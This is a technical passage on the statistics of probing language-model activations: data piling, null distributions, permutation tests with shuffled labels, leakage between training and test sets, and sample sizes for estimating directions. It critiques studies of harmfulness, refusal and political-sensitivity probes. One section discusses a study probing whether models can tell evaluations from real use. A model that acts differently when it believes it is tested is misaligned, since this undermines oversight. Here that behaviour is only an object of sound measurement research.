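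Statisticians call this data piling, because all the points in each class pile up at a single value. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) explains that Fisher's problem is therefore well defined only in low dimensions. Ahn and Marron (2010) studied the maximal data piling direction, which puts the two piles farther apart than any other direction with zero spread within each class. For 48 arbitrarily labeled points with unit variance in 4,096 dimensions, the piles are about 18.4 units apart. A plot along this direction would show two perfectly tight clusters with a wide gap between them, purely by chance.

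*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) handles the missing inverse by adding a constant $\lambda$ to the estimated variance in every direction. The paper notes that if the covariance estimate has no inverse, shrinking $\lambda$ to zero does not recover Fisher's discriminant. It gives the maximal data piling direction, which is the part of the mean difference outside the span of the within-class deviations. Adding $\lambda$ makes the ratio finite, but the ratio can still be large when there is no real difference between the classes. If $\lambda$ equals the average variance per dimension, the 48 arbitrarily labeled points still have a squared distance of about 340, because almost all of the mean difference lies in directions where the estimated variance is just $\lambda$.

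*Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) describes "second" data piling directions, along which independent test points also pile up by class as the number of dimensions grows. In the limit, the best of these directions can classify new points perfectly. This can't happen with arbitrary labels, because no direction fitted to them predicts the labels of new points.

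### Hotelling's T-squared

When $d$ is no larger than $N-2$, the maximised ratio has a known null distribution. For classes of equal size, Hotelling's $T^2$ is the ratio multiplied by $n/2$:

$$T^2 = \frac{n}{2}\,v^\top S^{-1} v = \frac{n}{2}\,F_{\max}.$$

Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, gives the exact result. If both samples come from Gaussian distributions with the same mean and covariance, then

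$$\frac{N-d-1}{d\,(N-2)}\;T^2 \sim F_{d,\;N-d-1},$$

where the right-hand side is the standard $F$ distribution with $d$ and $N-d-1$ degrees of freedom. Its mean is $(N-d-1)/(N-d-3)$. Solving for the maximised ratio,

$$\mathbb{E}\,F_{\max} = \frac{2}{n}\cdot d\cdot\frac{N-2}{N-3-d}.$$

If the true covariance matrix were known, the mean would be $2d/n$. The last factor is the increase caused by estimating the covariance from the same prompts. As $d$ approaches $N-3$, some directions appear by chance to have almost no spread, and the search selects them. The mean is infinite once $d$ reaches $N-3$.

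The table below compares the null values for 48 prompts split into two equal classes, when all dimensions have equal variance. The last column gives the square root of the mean maximised ratio, so that it is in standard deviations, like the separation score.

| Dimensions $d$ | Trace ratio | Separation score | Root of maximised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 1.3 | 1.75 |
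| 40 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.04 | 18.5 | no limit |

The null value of the maximised ratio, unlike that of the separation score, doesn't depend on how the variance is distributed, because stretching the space changes $v$ and $S$ in ways that cancel. The same result holds for Gaussian activations reduced to a few principal components, provided the researcher didn't use the labels to choose the components, and $d$ is then the number of components. With 48 prompts, using 40 components is nearly as bad as using thousands of dimensions, while using 10 gives a null distance of about one standard deviation.

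### What noise looks like in principal components

Researchers often plot activations on their first two principal components, the directions along which the whole set varies most. Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so sampling affects these plots differently.

The variances along the principal components are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix. When the points are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the true eigenvalues all equal $\sigma^2$, but the sample eigenvalues spread out. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a central result of random-matrix theory, describes how far. Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, use it as a baseline for language-model activations. With $q = d/N$, the nonzero sample eigenvalues have density

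$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\sigma^2 q\,\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2\bigl(1 \pm \sqrt{q}\bigr)^2.$$

The law is exact only in the limit where $d$ and $N$ grow together, but it approximates finite samples well. With 4,096 observations of 48 dimensions, noise of variance 1 has sample variances between about 0.8 and 1.2. With 48 observations of 4,096 dimensions, the sample variances are between about 68 and 105 along the few directions that the points span, and zero along all others. The leading component then has a sample variance about a hundred times its true value, even though the true variance is the same in every direction.

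A difference between the classes shows in the leading component only if it is large enough relative to this noise. Let $\Delta$ be the true distance between the class means when the noise has unit variance. In a balanced set, each class mean is $\Delta/2$ from the overall mean, which adds a variance of $\Delta^2/4$ along the line between the class means. Random-matrix theorists call this extra variance in a single direction a spike.

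Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found that a spike affects the largest sample eigenvalue only above a threshold. Below it, that eigenvalue converges to the upper edge of the noise range, as though there were no spike. They worked with complex-valued Gaussian data, but the same threshold applies to real values. For two balanced classes, it is

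$$\frac{\Delta^2}{4} > \sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta > 2\left(\frac{d}{N}\right)^{1/4}.$$

For 48 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the class means have to be about 6.1 standard deviations apart. The required distance falls to 3.4 with 500 prompts and 1.9 with 5,000.

Two classes whose means are 5 standard deviations apart barely overlap along the line through those means, with less than 1% of each class beyond the midpoint. But with 48 prompts, they would look thoroughly mixed on the first principal component. Even at a distance of 8, which is above the threshold, the correlation between the labels and the prompts' positions on that component is only about 0.8. A plot with no visible clusters is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't distinguish the classes.

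A plot in which the classes form clear clusters is stronger evidence that they differ. Data piling can't produce these clusters, because the components are computed without the labels. Arbitrary labels have no connection to such components, so with 48 prompts the typical distance between arbitrarily labeled classes on the first component is only about 0.3 standard deviations. The clusters may still reflect a confound such as prompt length, and a search through many layers and pairs of components will sometimes find a split by chance.

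This protection disappears when the labels determine the axes. The same 48 noise points that look mixed on the first principal component will form two labeled groups about 18 standard deviations apart along their mean-difference direction. Some plots use the mean-difference direction as the horizontal axis and a principal component as the vertical one. The horizontal gap in such a plot needs to be compared with the null value of the separation score, even if the vertical gap doesn't.

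### How well real activations fit the assumptions

These calculations assume independent Gaussian points, and several examples also assume equal variance in every direction. Ettori and colleagues argue that language-model activations nearly meet these assumptions because models normalise activations at every block, training pushes the weights towards orthogonality, and the layers are wide. They conclude that the Marchenko–Pastur law approximates the eigenvalues well, and that hallucinated text moves activations towards it.

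The argument is a weak justification for equal variance. Normalisation fixes the overall scale of each activation, but it doesn't make the variance across prompts the same in every dimension. In the paper's own measurements, the variance of hallucinated sequences is concentrated along a few dominant directions. The paper's detector recognises hallucinations from eigenvalue statistics with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94, but these statistics can be informative even if the law describes activations badly.

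Other evidence, such as Henry's "rogue" dimensions, points to strongly unequal variances. The two Llama models without instruction tuning score 0.48 and 0.69 on Messenger's scanner, far below the 22.6 expected for 16 prompts per class with equal variance in 4,096 dimensions. So it would be wrong to apply the highest null values to real activations without checking their covariance.

Unequal variance can also hide a real difference. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) tested whether a linear probe can recover a number's remainder after division by 10 from language models' representations of the numbers 0 to 999. It compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text. The class averages differed more in the LSTM, yet its maximised ratio was about a hundred times smaller and its probe did no better than chance. The LSTM's averages differed mainly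 along directions in which numbers with the same remainder also varied widely.

Fu and colleagues assume that the within-class matrix has an inverse. With 1,000 numbers in ten classes, its rank is at most 990, so embeddings with more than 990 dimensions would need a correction. Their conclusion about separability doesn't depend on this assumption, because they also tested the probes by cross-validation, fitting them on nine-tenths of the numbers and scoring them on the rest.

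Heavy tails, where a few prompts have extreme activations, are another problem. Feng treats them as a main reason why methods built for Gaussian data fail. Suppose that one prompt lies so far from the others that we can treat the rest as being at the origin. If its activation has length $R$, it moves its class average by $R/n$ and adds $R^2/n$ to the variance of its class. The trace ratio is then exactly $1/n$, as before. But an outlier can make the separation score misleadingly low, because it also increases the spread along the direction in which it separates the class averages. In this example, the score falls to $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.35 for 16 prompts per class.

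Matched pairs lower the null values too. The explosive and birdhouse requests share most of their wording, so its contribution to the activations largely cancels in the difference between the class averages. If the two activations in a pair have correlation $\rho$ along every direction, the average of $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is $1-\rho$ times its value for independent prompts. The null trace ratio falls to $(1-\rho)/n$, and the null separation score is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the score, from 3.5 to about 1.75 in the earlier example.

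Near-duplicates within a class have the opposite effect, because they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts. Suppose each class of 24 prompts consists of six topics with four rewordings each, and rewordings of the same topic have a correlation of 0.5. Each class average then varies about as much as the average of 10 independent prompts, and the null trace ratio rises from 0.04 to about 0.11.

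When these assumptions are in doubt, a permutation test avoids most of them. It estimates the null distribution from the actual activations by repeatedly shuffling their labels and recomputing the separation score. If the prompts are matched, the test swaps labels only within pairs.

### Checking published ratios

*Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) gives a formula for its Fisher ratio, which is the trace ratio. It uses this ratio to compare factual and hallucinated answers in datasets of 1,000 to 20,000 examples, fitting the statistics on 70% of each dataset. With classes of equal size, the null value would be roughly 0.0001 to 0.003, so sampling could hardly produce a noticeable ratio. The paper interprets a high ratio as a sign of linear separability. A high trace ratio does guarantee a wide gap along the mean-difference direction, because the separation score is always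 at least $\sqrt{2F_{\text{trace}}}$, but classes with a low ratio can still be perfectly separable.

Itai and colleagues give no formula for their ratios and don't state how many pairs they used, so their results are harder to assess. Besides the 2.65 for harmful versus harmless requests, they found a peak ratio of 1.15 for questions about fictional versus real entities.

The ratio can't be the maximised version without a correction. Even with every pair in the datasets, 377 for harmful requests and 767 for fictional entities, $N-2$ would be below the model's 2,560 dimensions, so the maximised ratio would have no upper limit.

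If the score is the trace ratio, sampling error can't explain either value. With the 64 pairs that defined each direction, the null value is about 0.016, so 2.65 is 170 times as large and 1.15 is 74 times as large. Choosing the best of about 35 layers raises the null value, but not nearly enough to account for either score. Chance values vary most when all the variance lies along a single direction, and even then the class averages would have to be 13 standard errors apart to give 2.65. The null value would be even lower with more than 64 pairs, or if the two members of each pair were correlated because they share a template.

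If each ratio is the square of a separation score, the value expected by chance depends on the effective dimension. With 64 independent prompts per class, arbitrary labels would give about 2.65 at an effective dimension of 85 and about 1.15 at 37. Both dimensions are small fractions of 2,560, so under this reading neither ratio is enough to rule out a sampling artifact.

Itai and colleagues also computed a third direction, for ambiguous against clear questions, from the same number of pairs in the same model, and found no notable rise in its ratio in the middle layers. If the number of pairs and the choice of layer alone had produced the peaks for the other two directions, this ratio should have risen as well. This is evidence of a real difference for those two, but it isn't decisive, because the ambiguous and clear questions often differ by a single qualifier, such as a year, and such close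 matching would also lower the null value.

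## Experiments with shuffled labels

To run a permutation test on the 48 prompts, the researcher keeps the activations unchanged, randomly reassigns the 24 "harmful" and 24 "harmless" labels, and repeats the analysis. Because the new labels are random, the results show how much separation a small set of prompts and a flexible fitting procedure can produce on their own.

Golland and Fischl used label shuffling on medical scans, where researchers also have few examples and many dimensions. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe it as a test of whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data.

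### The procedure

1. Run the whole analysis with the true labels. Fit the probe or direction at every layer, score it and choose the best layer. Call the best score $T$.
2. Shuffle the labels and run the whole analysis again, including the choice of layer. Record the best score.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are $B$ shuffles, usually between 200 and 10,000.
4. Count the shuffles that scored at least as high as $T$. If there are $b$ of them, the p-value is

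$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

If the true labels are as meaningless as the shuffled ones, $T$ is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores. The chance that at most $b$ shuffles score at least as high as $T$ is therefore $(b+1)/(B+1)$. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that the more obvious formula, $b/B$, gives too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, the false positive rate is 9.5% instead of 5%. The formula can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can fix. In the paper's example, a study that runs 1,000 shuffles on each of 30,000 genes would get about 30 zeros even if none of the genes mattered.

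*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added 1 is exact when the shuffles are all different and none reproduces the original labeling. If repeats are possible, the p-value is slightly too high. The error hardly matters for 48 prompts, since there are about 32 trillion ways to label 24 of them harmful.

The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 200 shuffles, it cannot fall below 1/201, or about 0.005.

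### Which labels can trade places

The test is valid if every reordering of the data is equally probable when the classes don't differ. Zhiyanov, Shklyaev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Verification of Linear Classifiers* that this condition, called exchangeability, is weaker than independence. For example, if a researcher removes outliers without looking at the labels, the remaining points are no longer independent, but they are still exchangeable.

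When prompts come in matched pairs, the labels of individual prompts are not exchangeable. The true labels put the explosive and birdhouse requests in opposite classes, so their shared wording largely cancels out. Shuffling labels without regard to pairs puts both requests in the same class about half the time. Their shared wording then no longer cancels, which makes the shuffled scores too high, and the test can miss a real difference.

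The solution is to toss a coin for each pair and swap its two labels on heads. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) uses the same method to compare two layers of a language model as predictors of brain activity. It swaps the two layers' results within each participant, which preserves the dependence between measurements from the same person.

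The labels within Messenger's 16 pairs can be swapped in 65,536 ways, few enough to try them all and count exactly how often arbitrary labels reach the scanner's pass mark. Very small sets don't allow a useful test. Swapping the labels in every pair at once leaves the separation score unchanged, so five pairs give only 16 distinct labelings, and the p-value can't be lower than 1/16, or about 0.06.

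Near-duplicates within a class cause the opposite error. Suppose again that each class has six topics with four rewordings each. A free shuffle scatters the rewordings across both classes, which evens out the differences between topics. The null trace ratio for such prompts was about 0.11, but free shuffling would put it at about 0.04, so ordinary differences between topics would look like evidence of the safety concept. The researcher should instead move all four rewordings of a topic together, which leaves 924 ways to assign six of the 12 topics to each class.

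Restricting the shuffles can also control for a known confound. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) shuffles category labels only among words of similar length. The shuffled categories then differ in length about as much as the real ones, so length can't explain why the real ones score higher. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a probe study with four classes, shuffles labels only within groups of prompts that share a scenario. This approach works only if the classes overlap on the confound. If every harmful prompt is longer than every harmless one, for example, there are no labels to swap between prompts of similar length.

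A low p-value indicates that the activations differ between the classes, but not why they differ. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) wanted to detect whether a model had memorised a benchmark by probing for a difference between its questions and similar questions that the model had never seen. In simulations where the two sets differed in surface features and the model had memorised neither, a test on raw probe accuracy gave a false positive every time. A permutation test on real activations can also be highly significant when the classes differ only in format.

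### The best of many layers

A researcher who tests every layer of a 36-layer model has 36 chances to find a high score. If the layers were independent, testing each one at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 84% of the time. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but it is hard to calculate. The permutation test avoids this calculation. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels at every layer and records only the highest score, so the null distribution already includes the effect of searching across layers.

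Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct medical statements from incorrect ones and tested them on 200 statements about facts that were not in the training set. As a check, they trained probes on shuffled labels, which averaged an AUROC of 0.488 over all layers but reached up to 0.622 at the best layers. A score of 0.622 on 200 statements would be about three standard errors above chance at a layer fixed in advance, but shuffled labels can produce it when the best layer is picked from many.

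The alternative is to test each layer separately and multiply its p-value by the number of layers. With 36 layers, each layer would need a p-value below 0.0014, which requires at least 720 shuffles. A study with 200 shuffles could not reach that threshold at any layer, however strong the effect.

The same rule applies to every other choice that depends on the labels. When *Same Evidence, Different Target* uses the data to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, it repeats that choice in every shuffle. Braun found that skipping such steps can raise the false positive rate above its nominal level. At a nominal 5% level, a test that resampled the prompts but kept the fitted probe fixed gave false positives in up to 8.7% of simulations, whereas shuffling the labels and refitting the probe gave them in 2.0% to 2.5%.

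Braun's own result on real models depended on a similar step. The method subtracts a baseline, which Braun estimated by splitting the unseen questions in two and then held fixed across the shuffles. One test gave a p-value of 0.0075. But the baseline varied more between splits than the scores did between shuffles, and including the baseline's variation raised the p-value to 0.0745.

Refitting a ridge regression probe thousands of times takes little compute. Braun explains that the held-out predictions are a matrix multiplied by the list of labels, and that the matrix depends only on the activations. The researcher computes the matrix once per layer, and each shuffle then needs only one multiplication. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 2,000 prompts and 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

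### Frank's political prompts

Frank's 24 sensitive prompts cover six topics: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong, and COVID. Each prompt has a control, which is an equivalent factual question about another subject.

Frank used two comparisons to interpret the 100% accuracy on the fitted prompts. The first was the probe for food versus technology, plus probes for two more pairs of unrelated topics, science versus history and geography versus music. All three probes reached 100% at each of the 12 layers tested in Qwen3-8B and each of the 16 tested in Phi-4, a Microsoft model. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model treats political content specially. It could still reflect something real, because food and technology are different subjects and a model may well represent the difference.

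The other comparison, with shuffled labels, rules out that possibility. Frank shuffled the political and control labels 200 times in Qwen3-8B, and the probe reached 100% at every layer from layer 3 onward. All 200 shuffles matched the score with the true labels, so the p-value is 201/201, or 1. Cover's theorem predicts this for 48 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions. The ridge regression penalty can make a probe miss an existing separating plane, which may be why the result doesn't extend to the earliest layers.

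Accuracy on the fitted data can be informative when there are few dimensions. Zhiyanov and colleagues used the activity of two genes to separate 15 patients whose breast cancer had returned from 17 whose cancer had not. A straight line separated the groups with four errors. Only about 0.2% of the ways to divide the patients into groups of 15 and 17 would allow any line to make four or fewer errors. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the best line they found made 10 errors.

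For the 48 prompts, Frank switched to cross-validation with six groups, holding out one at a time. Shuffled labels now scored about 50%, while the true labels scored 73% to 100% across eight models. The gap was about 20 percentage points in Phi-4 and GLM-4 and about 50 in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1. The lowest score, 73%, is 35 of the 48 prompts, and random guessing would do that well about once in a thousand attempts. The exact p-value depends on how widely the shuffled scores vary, which their average doesn't show.

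These groups balanced the two classes but mixed the topics, so a probe tested on one question about Tibet could have trained on others. Frank's stricter test, which held out a whole topic at a time, gave the scores of 93.8% to 100% at each model's best layer. Frank says the test groups had 2 to 8 prompts each, but the listed groups total only 24 prompts. The reported accuracies fit groups twice that size. For example, GLM-4's 81% on Tiananmen is 13 out of 16. If so, Qwen3-8B's average of 97.9% corresponds to one error in 48 prompts, and GLM-4's 94.8% corresponds to four.

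Frank argues that the perfect scores are not a small-sample artifact, because if they were, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4 should also have reached 100% on groups of the same size, and they did not. The conclusion is sound, but the shuffled labels are better evidence for it. Arbitrary labels score about 50% on held-out prompts, and choosing the best of about 12 layers would not bring that close to 94%.

The sample is too small to support finer comparisons. Even if the prompts were independent, 48 correct answers out of 48 would be compatible with a true accuracy of 93%. Frank reports zero-width confidence intervals for the three models with perfect scores because resampling a list of correct answers always gives 100%. Frank also attributes GLM-Z1's lead over GLM-4 to reasoning training, but that lead is four prompts, and a sign test gives a p-value of 0.125 before adjusting for the choice of layer.

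The choice of layer mattered most for GLM-4 and Phi-4. Phi-4's accuracy fell from 99.0% at its best layer to 83.3% on average over the band of layers set in advance. Part of the 99.0% may be luck, or the band may include layers where the difference is weaker. Recording the best held-out score in each shuffle would show how much of the 99.0% could be luck.

Testing on held-out topics also leaves a confound. All six sensitive topics concern the Chinese state, and the controls are about other subjects. A probe that only detected text about the Chinese state would classify a held-out topic correctly, even if the model did not represent political sensitivity.

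### When chance is far from zero

Measures that can't be negative average above zero even when the variables are unrelated, so their null value is hard to guess. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, compares its scores with shuffled data for this reason.

The angle between two probes is an example. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions for household robots. Some are openly harmful, such as "ignite the curtain". Others are physically dangerous but use harmless words, such as "microwave an egg". The researchers trained one probe to separate 300 safe instructions from 113 openly harmful ones, and another to separate the same safe instructions from 187 physically dangerous ones. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the angle between the two probes' weights was 76.3°.

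Identical directions would have an angle of 0° and unrelated ones about 90°. An angle of 76.3° does not by itself show that the model represents the two dangers almost separately, because probes trained on random groups of unsafe instructions also point in very different directions. Wang and colleagues pooled the 300 unsafe instructions, split them at random into groups of 113 and 187, and trained a new probe for each group. Over 200 random splits, the angle between the probes averaged 60.4°, with a standard deviation of 1.6°. Each probe fits accidental features of its own prompts as well as whatever the groups share, and in a space with many dimensions the accidental features are enough to produce a large angle.

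The real angle is still ten standard deviations above the mean of the random angles, and none of the 200 random splits produced one as large. Wang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001, but the smallest p-value possible with 200 splits is 1/201, or about 0.005, unless one assumes that the random angles follow a normal distribution.

The two groups differ by more than a random split would, but this doesn't establish that they differ in the kind of danger, because Wang and colleagues sorted the instructions with a list of 25 keywords. The word "break", for example, appears in 34 of the 113 openly harmful instructions. Sorting by keyword could produce a large angle through vocabulary alone, and random splits don't control for that. The researchers also ran the random splits only on the smallest of their four Qwen models, so there is no null value to compare with the angles of 72° to 74°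 in the other three.

Even AUROC can have a null value other than 0.5. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues built 10,000 instructions from 650 combinations of an object and a place. They balanced the set so that each object and each place appeared about equally often in safe and unsafe instructions. They gave the combinations arbitrary labels with the same balance. When they split the instructions randomly for cross-validation, the AUROC for the arbitrary labels was 0.735, because the training and test sets contained the same combinations.

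When they kept each combination entirely in one set, the arbitrary labels fell to 0.398, below chance. This is because of the balancing. If an object appears equally often in both classes, removing one of its safe combinations leaves mostly unsafe ones for training, so the probe tends to predict the wrong class. The true labels scored 0.718 under the same conditions, which should be compared with 0.398 rather than 0.5. The researchers had chosen the layer using randomly split data, which may favour the true labels somewhat.

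### Shuffled labels on held-out data

Without shared items or strict balancing of this kind, probes trained on arbitrary labels should average near chance on held-out data. The test labels are random, so nothing in the training prompts can predict them, however badly the probe overfits. An average near 50% is a useful check that no information has leaked from the test set into training. The spread of the shuffled scores is more informative, because it shows how high a probe can score by chance on a test set of that size.

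In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) gave nine vision-language models the same questions with either the original image or a black one. A probe on the activations distinguished the two conditions with at least 99% accuracy at the best layer of every model. To answer the objection that any two kinds of input might be separable, they took 1,000 activations for original images from each of three models, randomly split them into two equal classes, and trained the same probe. Average held-out accuracy was 48% to 49%, and no layer exceeded 53%.

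Hong and Quan conclude that the original probe specifically detects visual content. But their random labels split one kind of input into two groups, while the objection was about two different kinds of input. Frank's food and technology prompts are closer to the control they needed, which here could be a comparison between indoor and outdoor photographs or between bright and dark ones. Hong and Quan's separate test with images of random noise does help, because it shows that the result doesn't depend on the image being black.

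### Random directions

Another common control replaces the direction found by the analysis with a random one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used this control in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a study of whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use. They computed a mean-difference direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was addressed to a model talking to a real user, and the other to a model talking to an evaluator. They used this direction to separate 100 real user prompts from 100 prompts in an honesty benchmark, and the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models. Random directions averaged about 0.5 at every layer, which they take as confirmation that the separation is specific to their direction.

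The average AUROC of random directions would be 0.5 for any data, even if the two sets of prompts were far apart. This is because a random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

The spread of the random scores depends on the data. Along a random direction, the typical distance between the class means is about $\sqrt{2F_{\text{trace}}}$ standard deviations, and for normally distributed classes an AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to a distance of 0.74. If the trace ratio between the two test sets were 0.27, about one random direction in six would score above 0.7 and another one in six below 0.3. Heidari and colleagues report that the random scores stayed close to 0.5, which suggests that few directions scored that far from 0.5. But they used 10 random runs, so a comparison with those runs can't give a p-value below 1/11,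 or about 0.09.

A random direction also doesn't go through the search that produced the real one, in which Heidari and colleagues computed a direction from activations and reported the best layer. Unlike a random direction, one computed from activations tends to point where they vary most, and two collections of prompts are likely to differ there too. A closer control would swap the labels at random within the 16 pairs, recompute the direction at every layer and record the highest AUROC on the same 200 test prompts.

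Elsewhere in the study, Heidari and colleagues did repeat the search over layers for random directions. They measured the correlation between a prompt's score along a direction and how clearly the model writes that it is being tested, and took the strongest correlation at any layer. The real direction did better than the random baseline in only two of the six models, with 0.188 against 0.134 in Qwen3-32B and 0.159 against 0.124 in Olmo3-7B. The baseline was the highest result from 10 random draws, which makes the comparison somewhat stricter than repeating the search over layers alone.

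## Experiments with new and resampled prompts

Fitting to arbitrary labels gives, on average, about 50% accuracy and zero separation on held-out prompts, in any number of dimensions. A researcher who tests on new prompts therefore doesn't have to work out how much separation the fitting procedure creates. But a few dozen prompts still give an imprecise estimate of accuracy, and the test prompts may be less new than they look.

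### What a perfect held-out score shows

Suppose a researcher fits a probe, leaves it fixed and tests it on $m$ independent new prompts. If its true accuracy is $a$, it gets all of them right with probability $a^m$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the accuracy at which a perfect score would still occur 5% of the time:

$$a_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/m}.$$

The bound is 86% for 20 correct answers out of 20 and 94% for 48 out of 48. Showing that accuracy is at least 99% takes 299 prompts without an error.

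The bound is looser for each class separately. If 24 of the 48 test prompts are harmless and the probe flags none of them, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 12%. This matters for a monitor because most of the requests it processes are harmless.

Small studies usually rely on cross-validation, in which each prompt is held out for testing in some round. The probes fitted in different rounds share most of their training prompts, so their errors are not independent and the binomial bound is only a rough guide. Varoquaux (2018), in *Cross-validation failure*, studied this problem in brain imaging, where samples are also small. He found error bars of about ±10 percentage points for 100 samples, and the usual estimate, the standard error across rounds, was much too small. For 48 prompts and a true accuracy of 75%, the binomial formula alone gives about ±12 points. Choosing the best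 layer by its held-out score also biases the accuracy estimate upward, as in Frank's results.

### Leakage between training and test prompts

Held-out accuracy can be misleading when test prompts resemble training prompts in ways that new prompts would not. Whether it is too high or too low depends on what the training and test prompts have in common.

Near-duplicate prompts with the same label raise held-out accuracy. Suppose a dataset has 12 topics with four rewordings each, and six topics are assigned arbitrarily to each class. If the researcher holds out one prompt at a time, the other three rewordings stay in the training set with the same label. With a correlation of 0.5 between rewordings and an effective dimension of 100, a classifier that picks the nearer class average would get roughly 90% of the held-out prompts right, even though the classes have no meaning.

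Splitting matched pairs between the training and test sets has the opposite effect. If the birdhouse question is in the training set as "harmless" and the explosive question is in the test set, their shared wording makes the probe more likely to label the explosive question "harmless". The probe then does worse than it would on unrelated new prompts, and its accuracy can fall below 50% when the labels are arbitrary.

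The remedy in both cases is to put each pair or topic entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. But this reduces the number of independent tests. If prompts on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together, a perfect score on six held-out topics, the number in Frank's study, supports a lower bound of only 61%.

Keeping groups together does not help when all the prompts in a class share a template. If every harmful prompt begins with "How do I" and every harmless one with "Please", this difference appears in both the training and test sets of every split, and the probe will pass the test because of this confound.

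### How many prompts it takes to find a direction

Some studies compare a direction with other directions or use it to steer the model, so they need an accurate direction as well as an accurate classifier. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the class means, $D = \lVert\delta\rVert^2$ its squared length, and $T = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ the total variance within a class.

The estimated difference from $n$ prompts per class is $v = \delta + e$, where $e$ is sampling error with an average squared length of $2T/n$. When the variance is spread over many dimensions, $e$ is nearly perpendicular to $\delta$. The squared length of $v$ is then about $D + 2T/n$, and its component along $\delta$ has a squared length of about $D$. So the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is

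$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{D}{D + 2T/n} = \frac{F}{F + 1/n},$$

where $F = D/2T$ is the true trace ratio. With $n = 1/F$ prompts per class, signal and error contribute equally and the cosine is 0.71. A cosine of 0.95 takes about nine times as many.

If two class means are 4 standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, the trace ratio is about 0.002. A direction fitted to 16 prompts per class would then have a cosine of only 0.17 with the true direction, and a cosine of 0.71 would require 512 prompts per class. If the trace ratio is instead 2.65, which is one reading of Itai and colleagues' value for harmful requests, four prompts per class give a cosine of about 0.96.

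A classifier can work well even when its direction is inaccurate. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, developed a theory of classifiers that assign a new item to the nearer class average. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, a calculation of this kind gives

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{D/2}{\sqrt{(1+\tfrac1n)\,\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta + (\tfrac2n+\tfrac1{n^2})\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^2}}\right),$$

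where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is half the squared distance between the class means. The first term under the root is mainly the spread of the prompts along the true direction, and the second comes from errors in the class averages. The effect of adding dimensions depends on what stays fixed, as these values for five prompts per class and equal variances show.

| Dimensions | Accuracy if the trace ratio is 0.1 | Accuracy if the means are 4 standard deviations apart |
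|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 95% |
| 100 | 89% | 84% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |

In the middle column, the cosine between the fitted and true directions is 0.58 in every row. Accuracy improves because the error in the class averages spreads over more dimensions, so less of it affects any one new prompt. Sorscher and colleagues likewise found that higher-dimensional representations make few-shot learning easier when the distance between classes stays in proportion to their size. In the right-hand column, each new dimension adds noise but no signal. A handful of prompts is therefore enough when the difference between the classes is large compared with their total variance, and the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine how many prompts are needed.

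### Eleven prompts per class

A researcher can check a fitted direction by estimating it twice from independent prompt sets. By the same reasoning, the cosine between the two estimates is about $D/(D+2T/n)$, as is the squared cosine between either estimate and the true direction. If the labels are arbitrary, the cosine between the two estimates averages zero, with a typical deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$.

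Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, tested how much a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depends on the prompts used to compute it. Their score measures how closely a model's activations on harmful requests align with a direction taken from a safety-trained reference model. They computed the direction from 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts, then recomputed it with each of four newly written sets of the same size. Over layers 22 to 30, the ten pairs among these five directions had an average cosine of 0.939 and a minimum of 0.888.

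Arbitrary labels would rarely produce such agreement. If the five sets are independent samples, the formula implies a cosine of about 0.97 between each estimate and the direction they share, and a trace ratio of about 1.4. The shared direction may include more than harmfulness, because any feature common to the harmful prompts in all five sets would also make the estimates agree.

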